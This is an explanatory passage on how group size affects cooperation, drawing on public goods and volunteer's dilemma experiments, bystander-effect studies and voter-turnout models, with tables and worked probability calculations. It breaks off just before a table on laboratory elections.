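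Concern for others cannot be the only influence on giving, because the cost to the giver also matters. In Nosenzo and colleagues' experiment, a person must value others' earnings one third as much as their own for giving to be worthwhile, both in a group of eight with a return of 0.3 and in a pair with a return of 0.75. In the first round, however, the groups of eight gave 52% and the pairs gave 77%. Giving a token costs the giver 0.7 of a token in the group of eight and only 0.25 in the pair, so models in which people make errors predict a difference of this kind.

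### What counts as the effect of group size

Barcelo and Capraro conclude that the "pure effect" of group size is negative, and that larger groups cooperate more only when adding members raises the benefit of cooperating or lowers its cost. Isaac and colleagues found no sign of a negative pure effect. The results differ because Barcelo and Capraro kept the total benefit of a contribution fixed as groups grew, whereas Isaac and colleagues kept each member's benefit fixed.

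Which comparison is appropriate depends on the kind of good. A fixed total benefit fits Olson's exclusive goods, such as a set number of meals shared among more guests, and a fixed benefit per member fits his inclusive goods, such as a flood warning.

Isaac and colleagues' data include two comparisons in which a contributed token is worth the same total to groups of different sizes. A token is worth 3 tokens to the whole group both in a group of four at a return of 0.75 and in a group of ten at 0.30. Contributions were 43% in the group of four and 26% in the group of ten, where each recipient gets less from a token and the giver loses more by contributing it. A token is worth 30 tokens in total both in a group of 40 at 0.75 and in a group of 100 at 0.30, and contributions were 39% and 40% respectively. Spreading a fixed benefit over more people no longer reduced contributions, perhaps because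 the total was so large that nearly everyone willing to give already had enough reason to.

### How strong the tests are

Repeated experiments provide fewer independent observations than participants, because people who play together influence one another. Jeffrey Carpenter (2007) collected 2,100 decisions from 210 people in public goods games, but Nosenzo and colleagues count only 13 independent observations among them. Increasing group size from five to ten raised contributions from 37% to 54% at a return of 0.375, and from 50% to 70% at 0.75. Both increases are significant in a regression like the one Carpenter used, but neither is in Nosenzo and colleagues' conservative test.

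Carpenter formed new groups at random in every round, which brings each decision closer to a one-shot choice. The rise at 0.75 is an exception to the pattern in the other studies, where group size had little positive effect at high returns. With so few independent observations, it is hard to tell whether the exception is real.

Pooling many studies gives a more powerful test. Jennifer Zelmer (2003) combined data from 27 public goods experiments, and Nosenzo and colleagues report that she found a positive effect of group size that was significant only at the 10% level. Combining low-return games, where larger groups give more, with high-return games, where they often do not, should produce a modest average effect. Barcelo and Capraro point out that these were repeated games, so the average also includes any tendency for cooperation to break down faster in larger groups. The average effect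 on a single decision could therefore be larger than Zelmer's estimate.

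## Volunteer's dilemma experiments

In the volunteer's dilemma, where one contributor is enough, the symmetric mixed equilibrium predicts that each person volunteers less often in a larger group and that a larger group more often ends up with no volunteer. The second prediction holds only if individual rates fall fast enough to outweigh the extra people. In Franzen's experiment with hypothetical money, the rates did not fall that fast. Later experimenters tested both predictions with real money.

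The second prediction no longer holds if people volunteer slightly more often than in equilibrium. When volunteering costs a quarter of the benefit, members of a group of 12 volunteer 12% of the time in equilibrium. If they volunteered 16% of the time instead, the group would fail no more often than a group of three.

### Twenty rounds in groups of up to twelve

Goeree, Holt and Smith used this cost-to-benefit ratio in groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12 over 20 rounds. People volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted. Bland's reanalysis in *Application* shows that the rate fell less steeply than in equilibrium because average rates were closer to 50%.

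Contrary to the second prediction, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) report in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* that outcomes without a volunteer became steadily rarer as groups grew from 3 to 12 members. In equilibrium, they would become almost twice as common. Inexperience probably doesn't explain the difference, since people had 20 rounds to learn.

To account for the large differences between individuals, Goeree, Holt and Smith tried two additions to the model with errors. One was a warm glow from volunteering, and the other was a dislike of more than one member volunteering, with the strength of each varying between people. Someone whose warm glow exceeds the cost will volunteer at any group size, whereas someone who dislikes duplication has an extra reason to hold back in a large group when somebody else will probably act. At the precision that Bland estimated, a dislike of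 duplication worth half the cost of volunteering would cut the lowest possible volunteer rate from about 10% to between 3% and 4%.

Differences in how often people volunteer do not by themselves change how often randomly formed groups fail. If a fifth of people always volunteer and the rest never do, a random group of three has no volunteer 51% of the time, the same as if everyone volunteered one time in five. But if the groups stayed together, those with a volunteer would succeed every time and the rest would always fail.

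### One decision with real money

Each of the 648 participants in Kopányi-Peuker's experiment played the game only once. They had come to laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia for an unrelated study of asset prices and did not know that a second task would follow. Kopányi-Peuker told them the size of their group and gave them two minutes to decide. If at least one member volunteered, everyone in the group received €10, and each volunteer paid either €5 or €8, depending on the group. The next table compares her results with the symmetric mixed equilibrium.

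| Cost | Group size | Number of groups | Share who volunteered | Share in equilibrium | Groups with a volunteer | Provision probability in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €5 | 3 | 33 | 31% | 29% | 67% | 65% |
| €5 | 15 | 6 | 20% | 4.8% | 100% | 52% |
| €5 | 39 | 1 | 23% | 1.8% | 100% | 51% |
| €5 | 103 | 1 | 21% | 0.7% | 100% | 50% |
| €8 | 3 | 32 | 20% | 11% | 41% | 28% |
| €8 | 15 | 6 | 11% | 1.6% | 100% | 21% |
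| €8 | 39 | 1 | 23% | 0.6% | 100% | 20% |
| €8 | 92 | 1 | 18% | 0.2% | 100% | 20% |

The second prediction failed again. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, while a third of the groups of three had none at the lower cost and more than half had none at the higher cost.

The two largest sizes had only one group at each cost, so their perfect success rate comes from just four groups. The individual rates are better evidence, because each person decided independently. A group of 39 whose members volunteer 23% of the time fails less than once in 10,000 attempts. Even at 13%, the bottom of the 95% confidence interval, it fails less than 1% of the time. All six groups of 15 succeeded, but with some luck, since at a volunteer rate of 11% each has an 83% chance of success and all six succeed only about one time in three.

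Kopányi-Peuker also rejects the first prediction, because the volunteer rate does not fall steadily with group size. Her data do suggest a fall between the two smallest sizes. Her percentages imply that, with both costs combined, 50 of 195 people volunteered in groups of three and 28 of 180 in groups of 15. A difference this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The rate shows no sign of falling further beyond 15. In the groups of 39, 18 of the 78 people volunteered, as did 39 of the 195 in the largest groups.

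Differences in who attended each session could have affected these comparisons, because each combination of cost and group size, apart from the two groups of 39, had its own session. Women volunteered more often than men, for example, and economics students less often than others.

Raising the cost of volunteering from €5 to €8 clearly reduced volunteering only in groups of three. In the groups of 39, nine people volunteered at each cost, although the equilibrium prediction was fewer than one.

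The surplus volunteers cost their groups some money, but much less than failure would have. In groups of 15 at the higher cost, people earned €9.11 on average, compared with €2 in equilibrium. In groups of three at the same cost, where most groups failed, they earned about €2.50.

In a questionnaire afterwards, volunteers agreed more strongly that they had wanted to guarantee themselves some payment than that they had wanted to make everyone better off. That is a sensible reason to volunteer in a group of three, but in a group of 100 somebody else almost certainly volunteers, so people who gave this reason must have underestimated the chance that others would.

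### People who volunteer at any group size

Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, designed an experiment to look for people who want to be the one who helps, even if others would do it. In each group of two to eight people, everyone but one unlucky member received a $10 bonus. Any of the others could offer to give up $1 or $4, depending on the session, and the unlucky member then received $9 or $6. Potential volunteers had 30 seconds to decide and could not see whether anyone else had volunteered, and only the first volunteer paid.

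Bergstrom and colleagues classify anyone who volunteered at the first possible instant as a "let-me-do-it" type, because people who would rather let someone else pay have no reason to go first. "Last-resort" types will help if nobody else does, and "no-not-me" types refuse even when they are the only possible helper. In half of the treatments, the experimenters announced at the end who had paid.

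| Cost of helping | Payer named | Let-me-do-it | Last-resort | No-not-me |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | No | 22% | 38% | 21% |
| $1 | Yes | 36% | 29% | 17% |
| $4 | No | 15% | 15% | 40% |
| $4 | Yes | 19% | 23% | 42% |

Depending on the treatment, 12% to 19% of people volunteered somewhere in the middle of the 30 seconds, which none of the three motives explains. The published figure of 15% for last-resort types in the third row appears to be an error, because Bergstrom and colleagues' other figures imply 33%.

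When there were at least two possible helpers, the share who volunteered immediately did not vary significantly with their number. The share who never volunteered did rise, and when helping cost $4, it went from about 40% with one possible helper to about 60% with three or more. But if seven possible helpers each refuse 60% of the time, the member who needs help goes without it only 3% of the time.

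The true share of let-me-do-it types may be smaller than the table suggests. When the experimenters asked volunteers who should pay if another person had volunteered at the same moment, about a quarter of those who had gone first preferred the other person to pay. About half did when helping cost $4 and the payer would be named. The type may also exist outside the laboratory, since people on a bone marrow registry were 14 percentage points more likely than others to volunteer at the first instant, although the sample included only 23 of them.

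People who always volunteer set a minimum volunteer rate, which changes the outcome in large groups. Suppose that volunteering costs a quarter of the benefit, that 10% of people always volunteer, and that the others are self-interested and know this. In a small group, the self-interested members volunteer less often, which offsets the 10%, so the average volunteer rate and the chance of failure are the same as if everyone were self-interested. In a group of three, the average rate is 50%.

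In a group of 15, however, the average rate would have been 9.4%, and it cannot fall below 10% even if none of the self-interested members volunteers. From that size on, the rate stays at 10%, and each new member cuts the chance of failure by a tenth.

| Group size | Chance of no volunteer if nobody always volunteers | If 10% always volunteer | If 20% always volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
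| 6 | 18.9% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| 12 | 22.0% | 22.0% | 6.9% |
| 20 | 23.2% | 12.2% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 24.3% | 0.5% | below 0.1% |

Failure is therefore most common in groups of a certain size, 14 people if 10% always volunteer and 7 if 20% do. Above that size, failure becomes less likely with each added member. The argument holds whether the people who always volunteer enjoy helping, feel a duty to help or make mistakes, provided that their share does not shrink as the group grows. Even if only 1% of people always volunteer, a group of 1,000 almost never fails.

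Having some people who always contribute helps less when a good needs many contributors. Bergstrom and colleagues think that let-me-do-it types can overcome free riding unless the good requires widespread participation. If 20% of people always contribute and the good needs contributions from 30% of the group, a larger group is more likely to fail unless others also contribute.

### Online teams of up to 300

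The highest volunteer rates in large groups come from a one-shot field experiment. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, hired workers on a German crowdsourcing site to judge whether 30 online comments contained hate speech, which took an average of 14.5 minutes. After this paid task, they asked each worker to rate another 30 comments. If at least one person in the team did so, every member received a bonus of 90 cents.

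Between 51% and 55% of workers volunteered, whether their team had 3, 30 or 300 members. With nearly 600 workers at each size, the experiment was large enough to detect the steep fall that theory predicts, but could have missed a fall of a few percentage points. In a second experiment with 2,733 participants on the same site, between 52% and 55% volunteered.

Most workers had noticed the size of their team, since 93% recalled it correctly afterwards. They also did not treat the work as effortless. Among workers whose bonus depended only on themselves, 68% rated the extra comments, compared with 27% of those offered no bonus. If members of a team of 30 volunteered at that 27% rate, the team would fail less than once in 10,000 times. But the actual rate in teams was about twice as high, so most of the volunteering above 27% needs another explanation.

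Part of the explanation may be that workers overestimated how much their own decision mattered. On average, they put the chance that somebody else would volunteer at 61% in teams of three and about 70% in the larger teams, where the actual chance was practically 100%. By their estimates, volunteering raised their expected bonus by 35 cents in a small team, when the true figure was 21 cents, and by about 27 cents in a large one, when the true figure was zero.

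Workers who thought it more likely that somebody else would volunteer were also more likely to volunteer themselves. Those who put the chance 10 percentage points higher volunteered at a rate 5 points higher. Self-interest cannot explain this pattern, however. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that workers who believed others were doing the work did not want to look selfish, to themselves or to the employer. Another possible explanation is that workers who had decided to volunteer assumed that others would too.

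Hillenbrand and colleagues also argue that the purpose of the work matters. In a further experiment with 338 people, they told some that their ratings would be used in research and others that nobody would use them. When the ratings had a use, 73% volunteered in teams of 3 and 64% in teams of 30, a difference that was not significant. When the ratings had no use, the rates were 72% and 55%, a significant difference. But this does not establish that purpose changes the effect of team size, because with roughly 85 people in each condition, chance could easily explain why one gap was about 9 percentage points and the other 17.

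High volunteer rates guarantee provision but waste a lot of work. In a team of 300, about 150 people would do a job that needs only one, and at the average speed they would together spend more than 35 hours on it.

### Shared and unequal costs

In all of these games except that of Bergstrom and colleagues, each volunteer pays the full cost even if others also volunteer. Weesie and Franzen studied a version in which volunteers divide the cost equally, as when people share the work of painting a community centre. This makes volunteering more attractive, because others may share the cost. Solving their equilibrium condition for a cost of 40 and a benefit of 100 gives these results.

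| Group size | Volunteer rate, full cost | Volunteer rate, shared cost | Chance of no volunteer, full cost | Chance of no volunteer, shared cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 75% | 16% | 6% |
| 4 | 26% | 40% | 29% | 13% |
| 8 | 12% | 20% | 35% | 17% |

When volunteers share the cost, the chance of failure roughly halves in groups of four and eight, but it still rises with group size and approaches 20% in very large groups. Cost sharing cannot remove free riding, because people who don't volunteer still pay nothing.

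Weesie and Franzen mailed students at the University of Berne a questionnaire about these situations, with groups of two, four and eight and costs of 40 or 80 points. The 465 answers supported the prediction that people volunteer more when they share the cost. But the volunteering rates did not match the model, even after Weesie and Franzen allowed for attitudes to risk. The experiment therefore offers little support for the predicted rise in failures, which depends on those rates.

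Costs may also differ between members. If everyone knows who has the lowest cost, an obvious solution is for that person to volunteer and the others to hold back. This is an equilibrium, and it works equally well in a group of any size.

In the mixed equilibrium, by contrast, the member of a pair with the higher cost volunteers more often. Suppose that volunteering costs one member 20% of the benefit and the other 50%. The first member is indifferent between volunteering and holding back only if the second holds back 20% of the time, and the second is indifferent only if the first holds back 50% of the time. The first member therefore volunteers 50% of the time and the second 80%.

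Diekmann conjectured in 1993 that people with lower costs would volunteer more often. *Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* reanalyses his data, adds new experiments with pairs and groups of three, and finds that this was true in some treatments but not in general. Quantal response equilibrium fitted both sets of data best. Kopányi-Peuker reports that Healy and Pate (2018), by contrast, found that people in groups of two and six volunteered less often when it cost them more.

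### Helping against the clock

People who can wait may hope that somebody else will act first. Campos-Mercade (2020), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, studied this with 80 people in a Copenhagen laboratory. One participant, the "victim", started with 20 points and lost a point every second until somebody helped. There were one, two or four bystanders, who each had 24 points and could give up 4 points to help.

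In the main part of the experiment, each bystander chose in advance how many seconds to wait, and whoever chose the shortest time helped and paid. They made seven such decisions in changing groups, without knowing what the others had chosen. Unlike the members of Kopányi-Peuker's groups, bystanders earned nothing from a successful outcome, so only those who cared about the victim had a reason to help.

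| | 1 bystander | 2 bystanders | 4 bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystanders who chose to help at once | 61% | 18% | 11% |
| Bystanders who chose never to help | 25% | 29% | 35% |
| Average waiting time chosen | 5.6 seconds | 9.5 seconds | 11.0 seconds |
| Victims who received help | 75% | 93% | 98% |
| Average time until help came | 5.6 seconds | 4.2 seconds | 3.2 seconds |

The averages count people who never helped, and victims who never received help, as 20 seconds.

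Individuals helped later and less often in larger groups, but victims were more likely to receive help. If 35% of bystanders refuse, a victim with four bystanders gets no help less than 2% of the time. About 71% would have to refuse before victims with four bystanders fared as badly as those with one. Help also came sooner on average in larger groups, but that difference could be due to chance.

Campos-Mercade's basic model assumes all bystanders care equally about the victim and predicts that victims do worse in larger groups. He attributes the failure of this prediction to the roughly 30% of bystanders who never help. A victim with only one bystander gets no help if that person never helps, but a group of four rarely consists entirely of such people.

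In larger groups, most of the change came from people who were still willing to help but waited for others to go first. Their delays suggest that they did not merely feel less responsible for the victim, which should have made them switch from helping to not helping. Waiting can also leave a group without a volunteer. Babcock and colleagues (2017) gave groups of three two minutes to find one, and Kopányi-Peuker reports that about 84% of the groups succeeded, two thirds of them only in the very last moments.

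A larger group can be worse for a victim who needs help immediately. Victims with one bystander received help at once 61% of the time, compared with 34% for those with two or four.

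## Bystanders and helping outside the game laboratory

People in a game laboratory know the payoffs and know they are being studied. Witnesses to an accident are often unsure what is wrong and what they would risk or lose by helping, and they may be frightened. Psychologists began studying such situations after the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. They found that a person is less likely to help when others who could help are present, which is known as the bystander effect and is their best-known finding. Newspapers reported that 38 neighbours had watched the Genovese murder without calling the police, but, as Kopányi-Peuker notes, researchers later found no evidence of so many inactive witnesses.

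### A staged seizure

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) invited students to discuss their personal problems over an intercom, each sitting alone in a room. One speaker mentioned a tendency to have seizures, and later began to choke and beg for help. All the other speakers, including the victim, were recordings, so each session had only one real participant. Participants believed the group had two, three or six members, including themselves and the victim, which left one, two or five people who could help. Only the victim's microphone was on, so participants could not tell whether anyone else had acted.

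| People who could help | Participants | Reported before the victim fell silent | Average time to report | Chance of at least one report before the victim fell silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 85% |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The experiment had no real groups, so it measured how individuals behave, not whether victims get help. The last column shows the victim's chance of getting help, calculated from the individual rates on the assumption that bystanders act independently. That assumption is reasonable when bystanders cannot see or hear one another. Individual helping fell by almost two thirds, but the victim's calculated chance of help hardly changed.

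A larger group did delay help. Darley and Latané calculated that within 45 seconds, a victim with one bystander had about a 50% chance of getting help, while a victim with five had none. But many bystanders who had not acted by then did so later. All the participants who thought they were alone with the victim eventually reported the seizure, as did 62% of those who thought four others could help. If five bystanders each independently had a 62% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody would is less than 1%.

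These estimates are imprecise. Only 13 people took part at the largest group size, so the 95% confidence interval for the 31% runs from about 13% to 58%. The victim's chance of getting help from five bystanders could therefore have been anywhere between about 50% and 99%.

### The average effect and its exceptions

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 comparisons from studies between the 1960s and 2010, with more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations. By a common conversion, this roughly halves the odds of helping (the chance that a person helps divided by the chance that they do not). Someone who would help 80% of the time when alone would help about 68% of the time with others present.

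An effect of this size is too small to reduce the victim's chance of getting help. If two people each help 68% of the time and act independently, at least one of them will help 90% of the time. By the same calculation, two independent bystanders would be more likely to provide help than one, whatever the rate for a lone person.

The bystander effect varies widely between situations, however. Fischer and colleagues found that it was weaker when the situation was dangerous, a perpetrator was present or helping carried a physical risk. It was also weaker when the bystanders were all men or knew one another. Danger may weaken the effect because people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and feel more alarmed by it, or because bystanders can protect one another. Stepping into a fight, for example, may be safer if others join in, which makes the situation more like an assurance game than a volunteer's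 dilemma.

In one experiment, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. According to The Psychologist, when the man was small and thin, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those sitting with another person. When he was large, the figures were 44% and 40%. If two people sitting together each intervened independently at the 6% and 40% rates, the woman would get help 12% of the time when the man was small, compared with 50% from a lone witness, and 64% of the time when he was large, compared with 44%.

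### Street conflicts on camera

Real emergencies often have more witnesses than these experiments had. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019), in *Would I Be Helped?*, analysed surveillance footage of 219 conflicts in the centres of Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster in England, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of them, for example by making calming gestures, stepping between the opponents, pulling an aggressor away or comforting the victim. On average, 16 bystanders were present and nearly four of them intervened.

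Philpot and colleagues found that each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would intervene by about 10% (95% confidence interval 3% to 18%). If the chance of intervention in a conflict is 85%, ten more bystanders would raise it to about 94%. They did not test whether each person was less likely to act in a larger crowd, so their result is compatible with the bystander effect.

The footage also suggests that bystanders in a crowd do not act independently. If 16 people each independently had a 23% chance of intervening, the average share in the footage, the chance that nobody would intervene would be less than 2%. But nobody intervened in 9% of the conflicts. Some conflicts had few witnesses and others may have looked harmless, which could explain part of the gap, but people who can see one another may also join in or hang back together. Assuming independence, which works for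 students in separate rooms, can therefore make a crowd seem safer than it is.

The footage does not show that adding people to a crowd causes more intervention, because a serious fight may attract more spectators and also give them more reason to step in. Most of the cameras covered nightlife and business districts. Philpot and colleagues counted even a calming gesture as intervention, but they missed anyone who only shouted at the opponents to stop, because the recordings had no sound.

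Philpot and colleagues report that Stalder (2008) re-analysed an earlier collection of experiments, in which researchers chose the number of bystanders, and found that victims received help more often in larger groups when bystanders knew about one another but were in separate places.

### Requests by e-mail and a breach of silence

E-mail lets researchers vary the number of potential helpers while keeping the request the same. Greg Barron and Eldad Yechiam (2002) posed as a student and wrote to 240 people at the Technion, an Israeli university, addressing each message to either one person or five. The Tribune (2002) reports that 64% of people e-mailed alone replied, compared with half of those who saw four other addresses. But if five people each reply half the time, independently of one another, the student has a 97% chance of getting at least one answer, compared with 64% from a single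 recipient.

In *Electronic Helping Behavior*, Blair, Thompson and Wuensch (2005) used a wider range of group sizes. They sent 400 graduate students a request for the web address of the university library. Each message showed the number of recipients, but the other recipients' names were fictitious.

| Apparent recipients | Replied | Sent instructions or a link | Chance of at least one useful answer |
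|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| 2 | 33% | 31% | 52% |
| 15 | 14% | 11% | 83% |
| 50 | 14% | 13% | 99.9% |

The last column shows what would happen if all the recipients were real and replied independently at the observed rates. As in several volunteer's dilemma experiments, the individual reply rate stopped falling once groups were large. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, a reply rate of 14% among 15 people would mean a rate of only 4% among 50.

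One reason for the lack of difference between 15 and 50 recipients may be that e-mail programs showed only the first 10 to 15 names. People may also have mistaken messages with long address lists for spam, which would have reduced replies for reasons unrelated to free riding.

Other online studies gave mixed results. Blair and colleagues describe a study in which Markey (2000) asked for help in 400 chat rooms with between 2 and 19 people present. The person asking waited longer for help in fuller rooms, but room size made almost no difference when the request named one person. Since Markey did not assign people to rooms, fuller rooms may have differed in other ways, such as how quickly new messages pushed the request out of sight. Fatkin also found that personal greetings drew more responses to requests on social media, and questioned whether responsibility diffuses online at all.

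*The Sanctioning Dilemma* (Przepiorka and Berger, 2016) reports an experiment in which an accomplice broke the norm of silence in an open-plan train carriage, where passengers could see one another, by playing music on a phone. The experiment measured whether and how quickly anyone sanctioned the offender. This resembles a volunteer's dilemma because one passenger who risks an unpleasant exchange can restore quiet for everyone. Hillenbrand and colleagues list the experiment among studies that mostly found less individual volunteering in larger groups. However, passengers choose where to sit, and those who pick a nearly empty carriage may care more about quiet.

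### When a group does worse than one person

Suppose that a lone person helps with probability P, and that each of n people in a group helps independently with probability p. The group is less likely to provide help than the lone person when

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ < P, or p < 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

If a lone person helps 80% of the time, a group of five is less likely to provide any help only if each member helps less than about 28% of the time, a fall of about two thirds. If a lone person helps 40% of the time, each member's rate would have to be three quarters lower, below 10%. If a lone person helps 95% of the time, a fall of just over half is enough.

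Campos-Mercade (2020), in *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, combined this arithmetic with a model of when people hold back. Some people, whom he calls moral, care enough about the victim to help if nobody else will. The rest never help. The probability that a lone bystander helps therefore equals the share of moral people. In a group, moral people may leave helping to one another, as in the volunteer's dilemma. The next table shows the model's equilibrium when the burden of helping is a quarter of the value moral people place on the victim's rescue.

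| Share of moral people, and chance of help from one person | Chance of help from two people | Chance of help from five people |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 67% |
| 50% | 75% | 82% |
| 80% | 94% | 82% |
| 95% | 94% | 82% |

When few people are moral, those few help because they know the others probably won't. When nearly everyone is moral, people rely on one another, and a group can do worse than a single person. In groups of five, the chance of help stops rising at 82%, because moral people hold back more as their share grows. Campos-Mercade concludes that one person is more likely than a group to produce the moral outcome when most people would act if they were alone, and less likely when few would.

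He tested this with 378 people in Hamburg, who could each pay €3 so that a recipient would get €5. He classed people as moral if they paid when they were the only possible giver. He then formed pools of six people, told them how many had paid, and drew groups of one, two or three possible givers from each pool. When moral people were the only possible giver, about 85% paid in both mostly moral and mostly non-moral pools. With one other possible giver, 52% paid if their pool was mostly moral and 69% if it was mostly not. With two others, the figures were 40% and 60%.

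Recipients' chances of getting the money also followed the rule. In a further round, participants stated what they would do for each possible make-up of the pool. With two possible givers instead of one, recipients were 18 percentage points less likely to get the money if all six pool members were moral, but 19 points more likely if only one was. Having two givers became worse for recipients than having one when about five of the six were moral.

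Campos-Mercade re-analysed 80 of the studies that Fischer and colleagues had collected. Victims were more likely to get help from a group than from a lone bystander in 48 of them, and less likely in the other 32. Groups tended to do worse when lone bystanders helped more than about 80% of the time. The seizure experiment fits this pattern, since 85% of lone participants reported the seizure and the calculated chance of help was almost the same with five bystanders. The e-mail experiments also fit, since far fewer lone recipients replied and groups did better.

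This re-analysis is weaker evidence than it appears, as Campos-Mercade warns. His outcome measure is the lone person's rate minus the group's rate. If chance inflates the lone rate in a study, it also inflates this difference, so the two would rise together even if the rule were false. The Hamburg experiment avoids this problem by using separate decisions to classify people and to compare outcomes.

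### Free riding and other explanations

Psychologists have proposed that bystanders may hold back for reasons other than free riding. They may take one another's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong, or fear looking foolish in front of others. They may also feel less responsible because others would share the blame, which Darley and Latané called diffusion of responsibility.

Participants in the seizure and e-mail studies could not see how anyone else reacted, so other people's apparent calm cannot explain those results. It may matter more when bystanders are face to face. Fischer and colleagues found a weaker bystander effect when the other bystanders were real participants rather than accomplices who did nothing. Embarrassment is also unlikely to explain the seizure results. Participants did worry about overreacting, but no other bystander could watch them, and those who believed they were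 the only witness had the same reason to worry.

Free riding and diffused responsibility are harder to tell apart, because both can reduce helping even when bystanders are out of sight. Unlike diffused responsibility, free riding depends on whether another person's help makes one's own unnecessary. Blair and colleagues report that Lewis and colleagues (2004) e-mailed students a survey request, with the same four group sizes, and found no difference in response rates. A survey needs many answers, so recipients had less reason to think that someone else's reply would be enough. The result fits free riding, although recipients may also have assumed that the survey had gone to many people even when they saw only their own name.

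In Hamburg, moral people also held back more when the others were more likely to pay, as free riding predicts. But free riding does not easily explain why payment fell from 85% to 69% in the mostly selfish pools. The observed payment rates imply that one other possible giver in those pools would pay only about one time in seven, which would give a good reason to hold back only to someone who was barely willing to pay. Some people probably cared less about the outcome once another person shared responsibility for it. Behnk, Hao and Reuben (2017), in *Partners in Crime*, likewise found that two people sending a message together were willing to treat its receiver worse than single senders were.

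Some bystanders may not make a decision at all. Many of those who failed to report the seizure had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these people were still undecided. Hortensius and de Gelder (2018) argue that the presence of others increases a bystander's own distress and can trigger freezing or avoidance.

Field data on group size and outcomes cannot separate these explanations, because a larger group changes both what people expect others to do and how responsible they feel. Asking people is not reliable either. Participants in the larger seizure groups said they had been aware of the others but that this had not affected what they did.

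A better test keeps the number of bystanders fixed and changes how likely or able the others are to help. Darley and Latané tried this with some participants by having the other bystander say that he was preparing for medical school and occasionally worked in a hospital's emergency wards. A free rider should have been willing to leave the victim to him, but all five of these participants reported the seizure. Five is too small a sample to rule out free riding.

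## Voting in small and large electorates

In the games so far, everyone in the group wants the same good, but in an election two groups want opposite outcomes. Victory is a public good for the winning side, because supporters who stayed at home enjoy it as much as those who voted. A larger electorate could change how likely each person is to vote, how many votes each side receives and which side wins.

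### The calculus of voting

Merlo and Palfrey (2013), in *External Validation of Voter Turnout Models by Concealed Parameter Recovery*, trace the standard account of turnout to Anthony Downs (1957) and to later work by Gordon Tullock, William Riker and Peter Ordeshook. A person votes if

p × b + d ≥ c,

where p is the chance that the vote decides the election, b is what victory is worth to the voter, c is the cost of voting, and d is any satisfaction from the act itself, such as having done one's duty. Someone who gets no such satisfaction votes only if p is at least c/b. If going to the polls takes $5 worth of time and victory is worth $1,000, the chance of deciding the election must be at least 1 in 200.

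If a coin toss settles ties, a vote that makes or breaks a tie raises the chance of victory by 50 percentage points. So p is half the probability that the other votes are tied or leave the voter's side one behind. Suppose a million other people vote and each is equally likely to choose either side. The probability of an exact tie is then about 1 in 1,250, and p is about 1 in 2,500. Someone for whom voting costs $5 would need to value victory at more than $12,500 for voting to be worthwhile.

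Downs's account therefore seems to imply that almost nobody votes in a large election. The political scientist Morris Fiorina called high turnout "the paradox that ate rational choice theory".

### Turnout changes the chance of being pivotal

Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal (1983) objected that p, the probability that one vote is decisive, depends on how many others vote. Palfrey (2005) explains in *Laboratory Experiments in Political Economy* that zero turnout is not an equilibrium even when voting is fairly costly. If nobody else voted, a single vote would turn a coin toss into certain victory, so voting would be worthwhile if its cost were less than half the benefit of winning.

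Palfrey and Rosenthal also found equilibria in which nearly everyone votes. If two sides have 500,000 supporters each and all of them vote, the result is a tie, and anyone who stayed at home would turn it into a defeat for their own side. Such an equilibrium is fragile, because if each person had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to vote, the value of a vote would drop from half of the benefit to about 1.3% of it.

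In 1985, Palfrey and Rosenthal assumed that people have different voting costs and know only their own. Each person then votes if their cost is below a cutoff equal to the expected gain from voting. Levine and Palfrey tested this model in the laboratory in *The Paradox of Voter Participation?* (2007). Victory was worth 1, and voting costs were spread evenly between 0 and 0.55.

The smallest electorate had three voters, one who supported side A and two who supported side B. The A supporter votes with probability r, and each B supporter votes with probability q.

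- The A supporter's vote affects the result unless both B supporters vote, so it is worth ½(1 − q²).
- A B supporter's vote affects the result if the other B supporter stays at home, or if both of the other people vote and tie. It is worth ½(1 − q + rq).

A person whose cutoff is 0.275, for example, votes half the time, because half of all costs are below it. Dividing both expressions by 0.55 therefore gives

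r = (1 − q²)/1.1 and q = (1 − q + rq)/1.1.

In the solution, the A supporter votes if the cost of voting is below about 0.30, which happens 54% of the time (r). Each B supporter votes if the cost is below about 0.35, which happens 64% of the time (q). Side A wins 22% of the time, although it would never win if everyone voted.

With these costs, turnout in large electorates falls slowly towards zero as their size increases. An evenly divided electorate of 1,000 has an equilibrium turnout of about 8%, or 80 votes, and one of a million has about 0.8%, or 8,000 votes. The fall is slow because, as some people stop voting, the remaining votes become more likely to change the result, which keeps others voting. Turnout falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of the electorate's size, the same rate that separates success from failure in Battaglini and Palfrey's threshold games.

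### Elections in the laboratory

Arthur Schram and Joep Sonnemans (1996) ran laboratory elections with 12, 14 and 28 voters and found that the size of the electorate made almost no difference to turnout. Palfrey considers these data nearly useless for testing the effect of size. Everyone had the same voting cost, so the game had several equilibria with very different turnouts, and participants could not know which one to expect.

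Levine and Palfrey chose voting costs that left only one equilibrium. They used electorates of 3, 9, 27 and 51 students, and the larger ones were either almost evenly divided or split two to one. Before every election, they randomly assigned the students to sides and gave each a new private cost of voting. The students voted repeatedly and saw each result, so the elections were not strictly one-shot, but reshuffling the sides made it hard to reward or punish anyone.

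The table compares the turnout Merlo and Palfrey report from this experiment with the equilibrium turnout, calculated the same way as for three voters.

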